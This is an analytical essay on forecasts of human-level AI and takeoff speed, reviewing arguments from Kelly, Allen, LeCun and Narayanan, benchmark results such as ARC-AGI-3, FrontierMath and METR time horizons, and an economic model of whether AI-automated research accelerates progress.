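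Kelly also found no evidence in 2017 that AI was getting exponentially smarter. Kurzweil told him by email that AI improves by levels, each of which takes exponentially more computing and more complex algorithms than the last. Exponential effort then produces linear progress, which Kelly calls almost the opposite of an explosion. Kelly's point is fair, but Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 requires only a few more levels, arriving steadily. Newer evidence also weakens Kelly's case somewhat. Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, which found that performance on many tests has accelerated in recent years. That suggests faster than linear growth, although it falls short of a regular doubling.

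Kelly calls the belief that more thinking would quickly solve everything "thinkism". Cells grow at their own pace, so experiments on ageing take months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave things out, and someone still has to check them against reality.

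This seems to be the strongest part of Kelly's essay, and it works well against anyone who expects a cure for ageing within days. But it doesn't establish how many experiments a better thinker would need, and the number could be much smaller. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and could then predict the shapes of proteins nobody had measured. Those experiments had to come first, but computation then replaced a great many others. Kelly's argument would be much weaker if an AI made reliable discoveries about ageing, say, with a small fraction of the usual laboratory time.

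### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They accepted that machines might one day far surpass people but thought it would take a very long time. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their reasoning in steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and researchers can get the software in three ways:

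- they can reach a detailed scientific understanding of the brain;
- they can duplicate a brain, which still requires knowing how its parts behave;
- they can build something equivalent from scratch.

Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045 because of a "complexity brake". In a passage that appears in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so the brain gets harder to understand as they learn more. They thought the brake would slow AI research too, which in Bostrom's terms means that recalcitrance rises with every advance.

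AI Impacts objects that Allen and Greaves give too little support for their claims about the pace of research. Even if progress is slow and the goal is distant, researchers might still reach it by a particular date. Ruling that out would require some measure of the distance and the speed, which Allen and Greaves don't provide.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, replied a week later and complained that Allen had apparently not read the book he was criticising. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces much of the exchange. Allen and Greaves had written that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law and that such laws "will work until they don't". Kurzweil compared his law to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas particle, but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably, and he thought the same was true of many separate technology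 projects. The comparison makes his law look better founded than it is, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the statistics of its particles, whereas Kurzweil has a trend and no comparable derivation.

His better argument is that the genome is too small to hold a separate design for every circuit in the brain. Such a plan would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, but by his count the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information. The brain's roughly 100 trillion connections must therefore come from repeating a much smaller number of patterns. Experience later adds a great deal of information, but a machine can learn from experience too.

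This limits how much design a brain can contain, but it may not limit how hard the design is to understand, since even a short program can be extremely hard to work out. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* adds that Kurzweil should not treat the cerebellum, with its billions of repeated patterns, as a guide to the complexity of the cerebrum.

Since 2011 engineers have found a way around much of the problem. Allen and Greaves held that advanced software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". Developers of language models had no such understanding. They ran a fairly compact training procedure on an enormous amount of text, and they still can't fully explain how the resulting models work. This resembles Kurzweil's picture of a small design that learns, although he expected the design to come from studying the brain. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen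 to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) had objected within days that the singularity doesn't require understanding. Cannon was thinking of scanners that would let people simulate systems they did not understand. Like Kurzweil, he was right about the principle, but so far the progress has come from training on text rather than from the method he had in mind.

Allen and Greaves complained that the best medical programs couldn't work out that a tightrope walker must have a great sense of balance. In *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, an online discussion of their article, a reader guessed that by the time AI could do this, human-level AI would probably not be far off. Chatbots now make such inferences easily, but the example was a poor marker of progress towards human-level AI, because a model can get it right and still fail at much else.

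The claim that each advance takes more resources than the last still stands. AI has kept improving, but developers have also increased the computing behind the largest training runs about fourfold each year, according to Genewein and colleagues, so steady progress doesn't show that the brake is absent. Steady progress with constant computing and a constant number of researchers would be evidence against it. Human-level AI before 2045, built without a theory of the mind, would refute the original argument. A long stall in some ability that ended only when neuroscientists explained how people do it would support the argument.

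### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, accepts that machines can learn without a finished theory of the mind, but he doesn't think they can learn enough from text. He expects machines to surpass people eventually, but not by way of language models. In late 2025 he left Meta to found a company that pursues an alternative.

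Part of his case is about data. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in around $10^{14}$ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. From this, the child has learned that unsupported objects fall and that a cup still exists when it is behind a box. Much of that knowledge is never written down because everyone already has it.

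He also argues that errors accumulate. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has an independent chance $e$ of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, then an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1%, this is about 37% for 100 tokens and less than 1 in 20,000 for 1,000.

His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes an alternative, a *world model*, which is a system that predicts what will happen next in its surroundings. It would predict an abstract summary of the next moments of a video instead of every pixel, so it could ignore unpredictable details such as the movement of each leaf in the wind. A machine could then test actions in this model before taking them, much as Moravec's third-generation robot rehearses its cooking.

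The slow progress of household robots supports the argument about data, but the argument about errors now looks weak. AI systems have translated a 500,000-line program from one language to another, which would have been practically impossible if even one line in 10,000 had contained a fatal, uncorrected mistake. Models can run their code, detect failures and try again, contrary to the assumption that they can't recover from errors.

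LeCun would be wrong if a language model, trained mainly on text, came to match a typical person in all areas, including unfamiliar physical situations. For a fair test, people would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a language model, because developers already add images, tools and practice by trial and error. With enough additions, both sides could say that a successful system proved them right.

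### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton University computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did, and that people can stay in control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they are not predicting that AI will matter little. The word does invite misunderstanding, and in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer Yascha Mounk objected that something on the scale of electricity sounds fairly abnormal.

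They distinguish what a system can do from the power to change the world. A program may be able to write an excellent legal brief, but a client still has to trust it, a firm has to use it and a court has to accept the result. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to machine-learning researchers, divides the path from capability to effect into four stages. In software, models improve first. Companies then build products from them, such as coding agents, and programmers learn to use these products well. Finally the industry reorganises itself, perhaps with firms writing their own software instead of buying it. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even though programmers took up AI early.

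His main example is the electric factory. Owners at first replaced the central steam engine with electric power, changed nothing else, and were disappointed with the results. It took 40 years to learn that they could run electricity to wherever a machine needed it, which let them rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers.

The electrification of factories is a good example of how people can take time to adapt to a new technology. But AI might help people redesign a factory, which electricity could not do. Narayanan would presumably answer that people must still agree to the new design, retrain and rewrite the rules. That is probably true of hospitals and courts, but less obviously true of a new company that uses AI from the start and has no old habits to change.

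Narayanan and Kapoor's position on self-improvement has shifted. In 2025 they rejected fast-takeoff scenarios and saw no need to look beyond the world they described. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, giving recursive self-improvement as an example. That November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will test for it, among other things. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take self-improvement seriously, but they doubt most forecasts of it. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents produced.

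They still expect the transformation to be slow. In the same announcement, they say that human and organisational change will limit its pace more than AI's abilities will, and Narayanan defended the comparison with past technologies again in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). However, they do not treat the delays as fixed. If clinical trials hold up new medicines, for instance, they want to know whether regulators could speed up testing.

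Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe their worldview as "almost tautological", which makes it unclear what could count against it. The exception for discontinuities makes the view harder to test, because a defender could blame any sudden change on a discontinuity. It would still be wrong if most large professions reorganised themselves around AI within two or three years of the necessary models becoming available, without any sign of self-improvement. The 2025 essay also predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, so a clear and lasting lead there would count against the view. Software is the first place to look for such evidence, since Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades even there.

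None of this shows when a laboratory might build a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the pace of adoption even if a machine passes from AGI to ASI within a year. That would be the hardest test of their claim that capability is not power, because the machine might be able to achieve its goals without anyone adopting it.

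## The technical obstacles to human-level intelligence

John McCarthy thought AI needed more ideas, Moravec thought it needed more computing power, and most other forecasters expected it to need some of each. Together they named five things machines would need to match people: a general theory of problem solving, the ability to read ordinary text, common sense, perception and movement, and the ability to direct their own learning. Engineers have since overcome some of these obstacles, though not in the order Solomonoff expected.

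### A general theory of problem solving

Solomonoff's Milestone B, the general theory, had to explain how a machine learns from data and from its own experience of solving problems, and how it devises and tests new concepts. It also had to explain how a machine stores information in a form it can use later, and how to run all this on real computers. He saw promising starts in Lenat's programs, in Herbert Simon's studies of how scientists discover laws, and in Marvin Minsky's account of the brain as a large number of small problem solvers working in parallel.

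Nobody has produced such a theory in a form engineers can use. The closest is Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, which no computer can run. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, call the gap between this mathematics and working neural networks an open problem. They add that engineers may build a superintelligence before anyone closes that gap.

Solomonoff thought something "superficially like Milestone E", his name for human-level problem solving in chosen fields, might also be possible without the theory. His example was Japan's fifth-generation computer project, which was trying to put many expert systems into one very fast machine. He had doubts about the project because expert systems imitate conscious reasoning, and he suspected that much of the mind's interesting work is unconscious and works differently. But he also remarked that emulating the unconscious mind doesn't require knowing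 how it works. Language models support his point, since they learned skills that nobody knew how to write down as rules.

### Reading ordinary text

Solomonoff expected Milestone D, a machine that could read almost any English text, to come some years after the general theory, and he described three ways to reach it. Linguists could work out the grammar and meaning of the language, programmers could make machines respond correctly to English commands, or a machine could learn English as a child does, starting with very simple sentences. He wanted to combine all three but thought learning was essential, because the meaning of a word shifts with its context in too many ways to program.

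He was right about learning, but the graded lessons turned out to be unnecessary. Developers instead gave their models enormous quantities of ordinary text, and the supposed bottleneck did not stop them. By 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, a machine could read almost any English text and answer questions about it.

The training method has some claim to be Solomonoff's general theory. The same method works for text, images and program code, and predicting the next symbol from all the earlier ones is close to the mathematics of prediction that he had worked on. But it is a procedure for training a model, and it doesn't explain how the model devises and tests new concepts, which he listed as part of the theory. Even if the method counts as the theory, B and D arrived together instead of years apart.

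Milestone C, a machine that can usefully work on improving itself, has also been reached without the theory. AI systems now do useful work in AI research. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI places its November 2026 model at the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Milestone E is partly here. Machines can solve research problems in mathematics, but their record in science is mixed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes an exercise from the safety assessment of Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The 32 participants each used the model on a scientific problem about either rare earths or viruses that infect bacteria. The results suggest that the model works fast but still needs supervision. Twenty-seven participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, and graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would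 take 15 working days. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work.

AI has come this far without McCarthy's two Newtons and three Einsteins, but faster hardware alone would not have been enough. Genewein and colleagues attribute the steady gains in algorithmic efficiency mostly to many small changes, and less to breakthroughs such as the *transformer*, the neural-network design behind today's language models. They also point out that giving a brute-force search more computing power fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess, where programs improved by getting better at deciding which moves to examine. Over the last year, the later stages of training, in which models often practise on artificial tasks by trial and error, have begun to use as much computing power as the original training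 on text, or more.

### Common sense, perception and movement

Forecasters expected machines to get common sense from facts typed in by hand, as in the Cyc project, or from a robot body that learned by moving through the world. Language models instead got a good deal of it from text. Researchers have no agreed test for common sense, so it is hard to say how much the models still lack. NDTV reports that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told its summit in October 2026 that models were "in many ways superintelligent" at mathematics but could still fall short in aspects of common sense. The report includes no measurement to support his impression.

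Perception and movement have lagged furthest behind, as Moravec's paradox would suggest, but the newest results are better than the state of household robots would imply. RoboDojo tests how well an AI system can control a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports a score of 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Its predecessor, about ten weeks older, scored 27.6%. Anthropic says the model beat most systems built specifically to control robots and can do some tasks it wasn't explicitly trained to do. The company also published a video in which the model directs robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

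These are a company's own claims, and a simulation leaves out much of what makes a real kitchen difficult. If the skill carries over to a real one, it will have come from a model that learned language first, the reverse of the order Moravec expected.

### What is missing in 2026

Good and Hall both pictured machines that would keep learning, from teachers or by themselves. Today's models do most of their learning before release and then stop. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that present methods are not enough for human-level AI. They list three things these methods lack: continual learning, near-unlimited context or working memory, and robust decision-making in interactive settings. They separately discuss world models as an important research direction.

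*Continual learning* means continuing to gain competence from experience after training. A model's *parameters*, the numbers that hold what it has learned, normally stay fixed once its developer releases it. The model underneath an AI assistant is therefore no better at law after a year of use at a law firm than it was on the first day. Developers could keep adjusting the parameters, but a network that trains on new material tends to lose some of what it learned before, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

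The usual workaround is to let the model keep notes and search them later. Genewein and colleagues mention that some people already call this continual learning. Notes work well for facts, such as which client hates long letters, but may work much less well for skills, such as a negotiator's sense of when to stop pushing.

*Working memory* is the information a model can use at one time while it works on a task. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Researchers are trying designs such as Mamba and S4, in which computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and systems that retrieve material from an outside store when needed. Machines already far exceed people in raw capacity, since a language model can take in several books in seconds, but they have difficulty keeping track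 of the right information throughout a long task.

*Robust action in unfamiliar settings* means making good decisions when each action changes the situation and nobody has supplied a complete set of rules. The kind of world model LeCun proposes would help. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether engineers will have to build one into the machine or whether it will emerge reliably from training.

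Genewein and colleagues also describe a possible *abstraction barrier*. People formed concepts such as energy and debt from experience, whereas language models learn them from human writing. Models that can't form new concepts from raw data might get stuck at the limits of what people already understand. Solomonoff listed devising new concepts second among the things a general theory must explain, and it is still the least understood of them. Genewein and colleagues think that large groups of fast systems might get far beyond the human level even if each one met this barrier.

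### ARC-AGI-3

The clearest evidence about unfamiliar settings comes from a set of puzzle games that *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced on behalf of the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves, and plan. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games without any preparation.

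The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the machine needs $a$, the machine's score for that level is

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A machine that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%. The human standard, $h$, comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, so a typical person would score below 100%. Later levels count for more. A total of 62.7% could mean that a machine matched the human standard on levels worth about five-eighths of the total weight and failed the rest, or that it finished every level with about 26% more actions than the standard.

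At the launch in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. Later scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and records the model's moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older material when a session grows long.

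| Model | Month, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The first figure comes from the April revision of Henry and colleagues' paper, and the September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard scores for the last three models are less certain because they come from a news article, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's public results table lists scores from both harnesses in a single column, which makes the rise over the summer look steeper than it was.

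The gap between the last two columns is good evidence that working memory was a large part of the problem. OpenAI had noticed this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning. With these settings it scored 38.3% overall, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly five times the official 7.8%, but OpenAI reports only a tripling in its title, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games.

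TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. Retaining earlier work raised the score more than extra reasoning about each move did.

A comparison between companies should use the same harness for all of them, but the adapter seems the better choice for finding out whether a machine can do the task at all, because human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Chollet accepts settings that are available to all customers and weren't designed for the test. He objects, with reason, to software that contains knowledge of the games. With a harness built by hand for one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

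ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and made up its own shorthand to keep track of them. A language model can therefore build a usable world model of a small environment without the special design that LeCun proposes. But these games are orderly and don't change while the player thinks. Real-world situations, such as a wet floor or an angry customer, are much harder to reduce to rules.

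The games may no longer be unfamiliar to the later models, because the format had been public since March and developers could have trained them on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. One would expect these results if Opus 5 had been trained on similar games, though they don't prove that it was. One small private test also can't show how much of the general rise in scores came from such training.

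### FrontierMath and time horizons

Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores come from slightly different sets. The corrected tier has 43 problems, and Epoch declared it saturated after Astra solved the last one that no AI had solved before.

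There are signs of the same ability outside tests. Faisal writes that in December the ARC Prize team pointed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. thezvi calls it a "claimed" proof, and such a major result needs careful checking.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same set. Then it fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time the people needed. The *50% time horizon* is the length of task at which the curve crosses 50%, and the *80% time horizon* is the length at which it crosses 80%. In METR's results of March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of about an hour and about 15 minutes. A simple curve that fits both numbers is

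$$p = \frac{H}{H + t}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task and $H$ is the 50% horizon. On this curve, the model would complete only one four-hour task in five, and it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 36 seconds. The steepness differs between models, so these numbers are just an illustration. But they show why a horizon of an hour doesn't mean that anyone can safely hand over an hour's work.

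METR put the 50% horizon at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, it was about 12 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours, because it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute calculated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

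The choice of tasks limits what these figures mean. Most tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can score, and the people METR timed were skilled but usually new to the project. A long horizon therefore suggests that a model could replace a contractor on a well-defined job. It is much weaker evidence that a model could replace an employee who has spent three years learning how a company works, where the lack of continual learning should matter most.

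### Why a perfect score does not settle the question

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI did not go that far. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, prefers the term "jagged AGI" because the models' abilities are still so uneven.

Fletcher and Khan (2026) argue in *Pathways to AGI* that most tests measure competence in "closed worlds", where somebody has already stated the problem and decided what counts as an answer. Ordinary work often involves conflicting aims, partial information and unclear rules, so they treat parity with people at coding or translation as evidence of a specialised skill. They also cite Chollet's argument that developers can make a system perform well on a known type of task by giving it enough data. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can,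 as efficiently as a human can, and a few minutes with a puzzle game tests only a very small part of that ability.

A test also stops being informative once it is saturated, as has happened with ARC-AGI-2, the set of puzzles before ARC-AGI-3. The winning score in its annual competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a test of inventing new ideas, in early 2027. Its stated aim is to measure the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, so it has to keep looking for things that models do badly, though critics could complain that this changes the standard. A low score on ARC-AGI-4 would show that a gap exists, but not how much of human ability models still lack.

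Low scores have also turned out to be poor evidence that language models lack something basic, though a result under 1% in spring 2026 was easy to read that way. In July the essayist Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called 7.8% scandalously low compared with what people manage, but noted that it was about 20 times GPT-5.5's score three months earlier. He wrote that models would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend continued, and with the adapter they did so in less than two months.

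On short, well-specified mental tasks, the best models of late 2026 probably outperform a typical person most of the time. It is less clear whether they do so in jobs that last for months and have to be learned along the way, which ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath and METR's tasks hardly test. Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann has proposed an Economic Turing Test that comes closer to testing this. An AI passes it for a particular job if it does the work and the employer decides to hire it without knowing that it is a machine. Mann would call AI "transformative" once it passed the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. The employer makes that decision early, though, so asking again after a year would be more informative.

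## Whether AI that does AI research speeds up progress

Until recently, people did all the research that made AI better. If AI does that research, progress could speed up, because better AI amounts to more and better researchers. It could also slow down, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The length of the takeoff depends mostly on which effect is larger. Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for weighing the two. An outside assessment of a company where AI does part of the research has also been available since November 2026.

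### A model with a brake

Let $S$ be the level of software, meaning how much AI performance developers get from a given amount of computing power, and let $R$ be the amount of research. The standard model is

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,R^{a}\,S^{-b}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of software, and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $a$ describes how much extra research raises the growth rate. At $a = 1$, doubling the research doubles the growth rate, but the real value is probably lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $b$ describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. At $b = 0.5$, each doubling of $S$ cuts the growth rate by about 30% unless research increases to compensate. This exponent expresses Bostrom's recalcitrance in a form that people can try to measure.

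While people do all the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. Once AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. $R$ then rises in proportion to $S$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to $S^{a-b}$. Growth speeds up if $a$ is larger than $b$ and slows down if it is smaller, even though machines do all the research in both cases.

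Suppose the first doubling of $S$ takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes $q = 2^{-(a-b)}$ times as long as the one before, so the doubling times form a geometric series. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take

$$T = 12 \times \frac{1-q^{10}}{1-q}$$

months, or simply 120 months if $q = 1$.

| $a - b$ | Length of the tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
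| 0.2 | 3.4 months | 70 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 120 months |
| −0.2 | 42 months | 242 months |

Fairly small differences in the exponents therefore determine whether a thousandfold gain takes six years or twenty. In the top row, growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity after about 93 months. In the bottom row there is no explosion, but a thousandfold improvement in twenty years with no extra chips would still be substantial progress.

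Solomonoff's equation for the price of computing includes no such slowdown. In these terms, he set $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the ten doublings would take just under 24 months.

### Estimates of the exponents

Researchers usually estimate the ratio $a/b$. If research and software have both grown at steady rates, the ratio is the number of times software doubled for each doubling of research. A ratio above 1 means the loop speeds up.

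In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated the ratio for several kinds of software, including about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the ratio for AI software is probably above 1. In later work Davidson used a central value of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers outcomes from a marked slowdown to a rapid intelligence explosion.

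Even an exact ratio would give only the direction. The ratio is 1.25 both for $a = 1$ and $b = 0.8$ and for $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.4$. But the difference $a - b$ is 0.2 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so the ten doublings take 70 months in the first and 90 in the second.

Much of the uncertainty is about what to count as research. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms triple the performance of a given amount of computing each year, which is about 1.6 doublings. If the amount of research doubles yearly, the ratio of performance doublings to research doublings is 1.6. If research triples, the ratio is exactly 1, and if it quadruples, the ratio is 0.8. Counting only people, whose numbers grow fairly slowly, therefore tends to suggest an explosion, while counting the computing power they use for experiments may suggest a slowdown from the same data.

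### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad's main objection to the intelligence explosion is that good ideas get harder to find. He relies on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that chipmakers kept up the pace of Moore's law between 1971 and 2014 only by increasing their research effort eighteenfold. Anyone who assumes, as Good did, that a better designer will obviously keep finding better designs has to explain why machines wouldn't face the same difficulty.

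This seems right as a reply to Good, but the same numbers lead to a different conclusion in the model. Over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while an eighteenfold increase in research is only about four doublings. That gives a ratio of about 5, well above 1. If each doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have sped up enormously. So an explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find, but only if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

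But chips are an unusually favourable case. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a ratio of about a third for the whole American economy. AI software could resemble either chips or the wider economy, and its ratio could also fall over time as programs approach any limits. Thorstad has good reason to ask for positive evidence that the growth would last.

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam made a related objection in his 2014 essay *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*. He argued that a company like Intel is already a kind of superhuman intelligence, since it combines tens of thousands of people with a great many computers. It uses its chips to design better chips, and its progress has been steady rather than explosive. But Intel's faster chips didn't supply it with more engineers. People still did most of the thinking, so Intel never completed the feedback loop on which the argument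 for an intelligence explosion depends. Naam's example is still good evidence against the looser claim that any organisation that improves its own tools will make explosive progress.

### Do experiments need more chips?

So far the model includes only the thinking part of research. Testing an idea in AI usually requires training an AI model, which takes chips. If thinking and chips are *complements*, adding one helps little without more of the other, and a million artificial researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. If they are *substitutes*, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

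In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether thinking can substitute for computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that the two were substitutes in their basic model, but complements in a version that assumes useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The data can't settle the dispute if the answer depends on that assumption.

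People who expect an explosion point out that good researchers waste fewer experiments because they choose better ideas, test them on small models, and stop failing runs early. Sceptics answer that some improvements work on a small model but fail on a large one, so researchers eventually have to pay for the large test.

A little evidence comes from inside a laboratory. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* quotes an Anthropic researcher who says that promising directions have turned up because people "can spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see which ones work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) cites another researcher, who recalled that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. In both cases researchers were short of working hours, not chips. But each additional idea also has to be tested, so chips may become the new shortage.

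### Counting code and asking staff

Code is the easiest thing for a company to count. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate the effect on research as a whole, which must be less than eightfold because coding is only part of a researcher's job. On standard economic assumptions, he found that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful because there is little pressure to keep code short when agents can produce it quickly. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

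Anthropic also tracks how much of its research Claude does from beginning to end. Rodriguez reports that this share rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter in August, with people still supervising. This is closer to what the model needs, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research gets done. If Claude took over work that people could already do quickly, the company might hardly have gained any time.

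Another method is to ask the staff. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR had reason to be wary, because in a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

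The figures that matter most for takeoff measure how fast the models themselves improve. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this, which is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez notes that the company's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up at less than twofold. Its later estimates rose slightly. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7 times.

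### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to check such claims against its internal data. METR's staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training and of efficiency gains, figures on computing power and staff numbers, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 people. They didn't try the unreleased models and hadn't asked to.

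Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double the earlier pace, which METR measured between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

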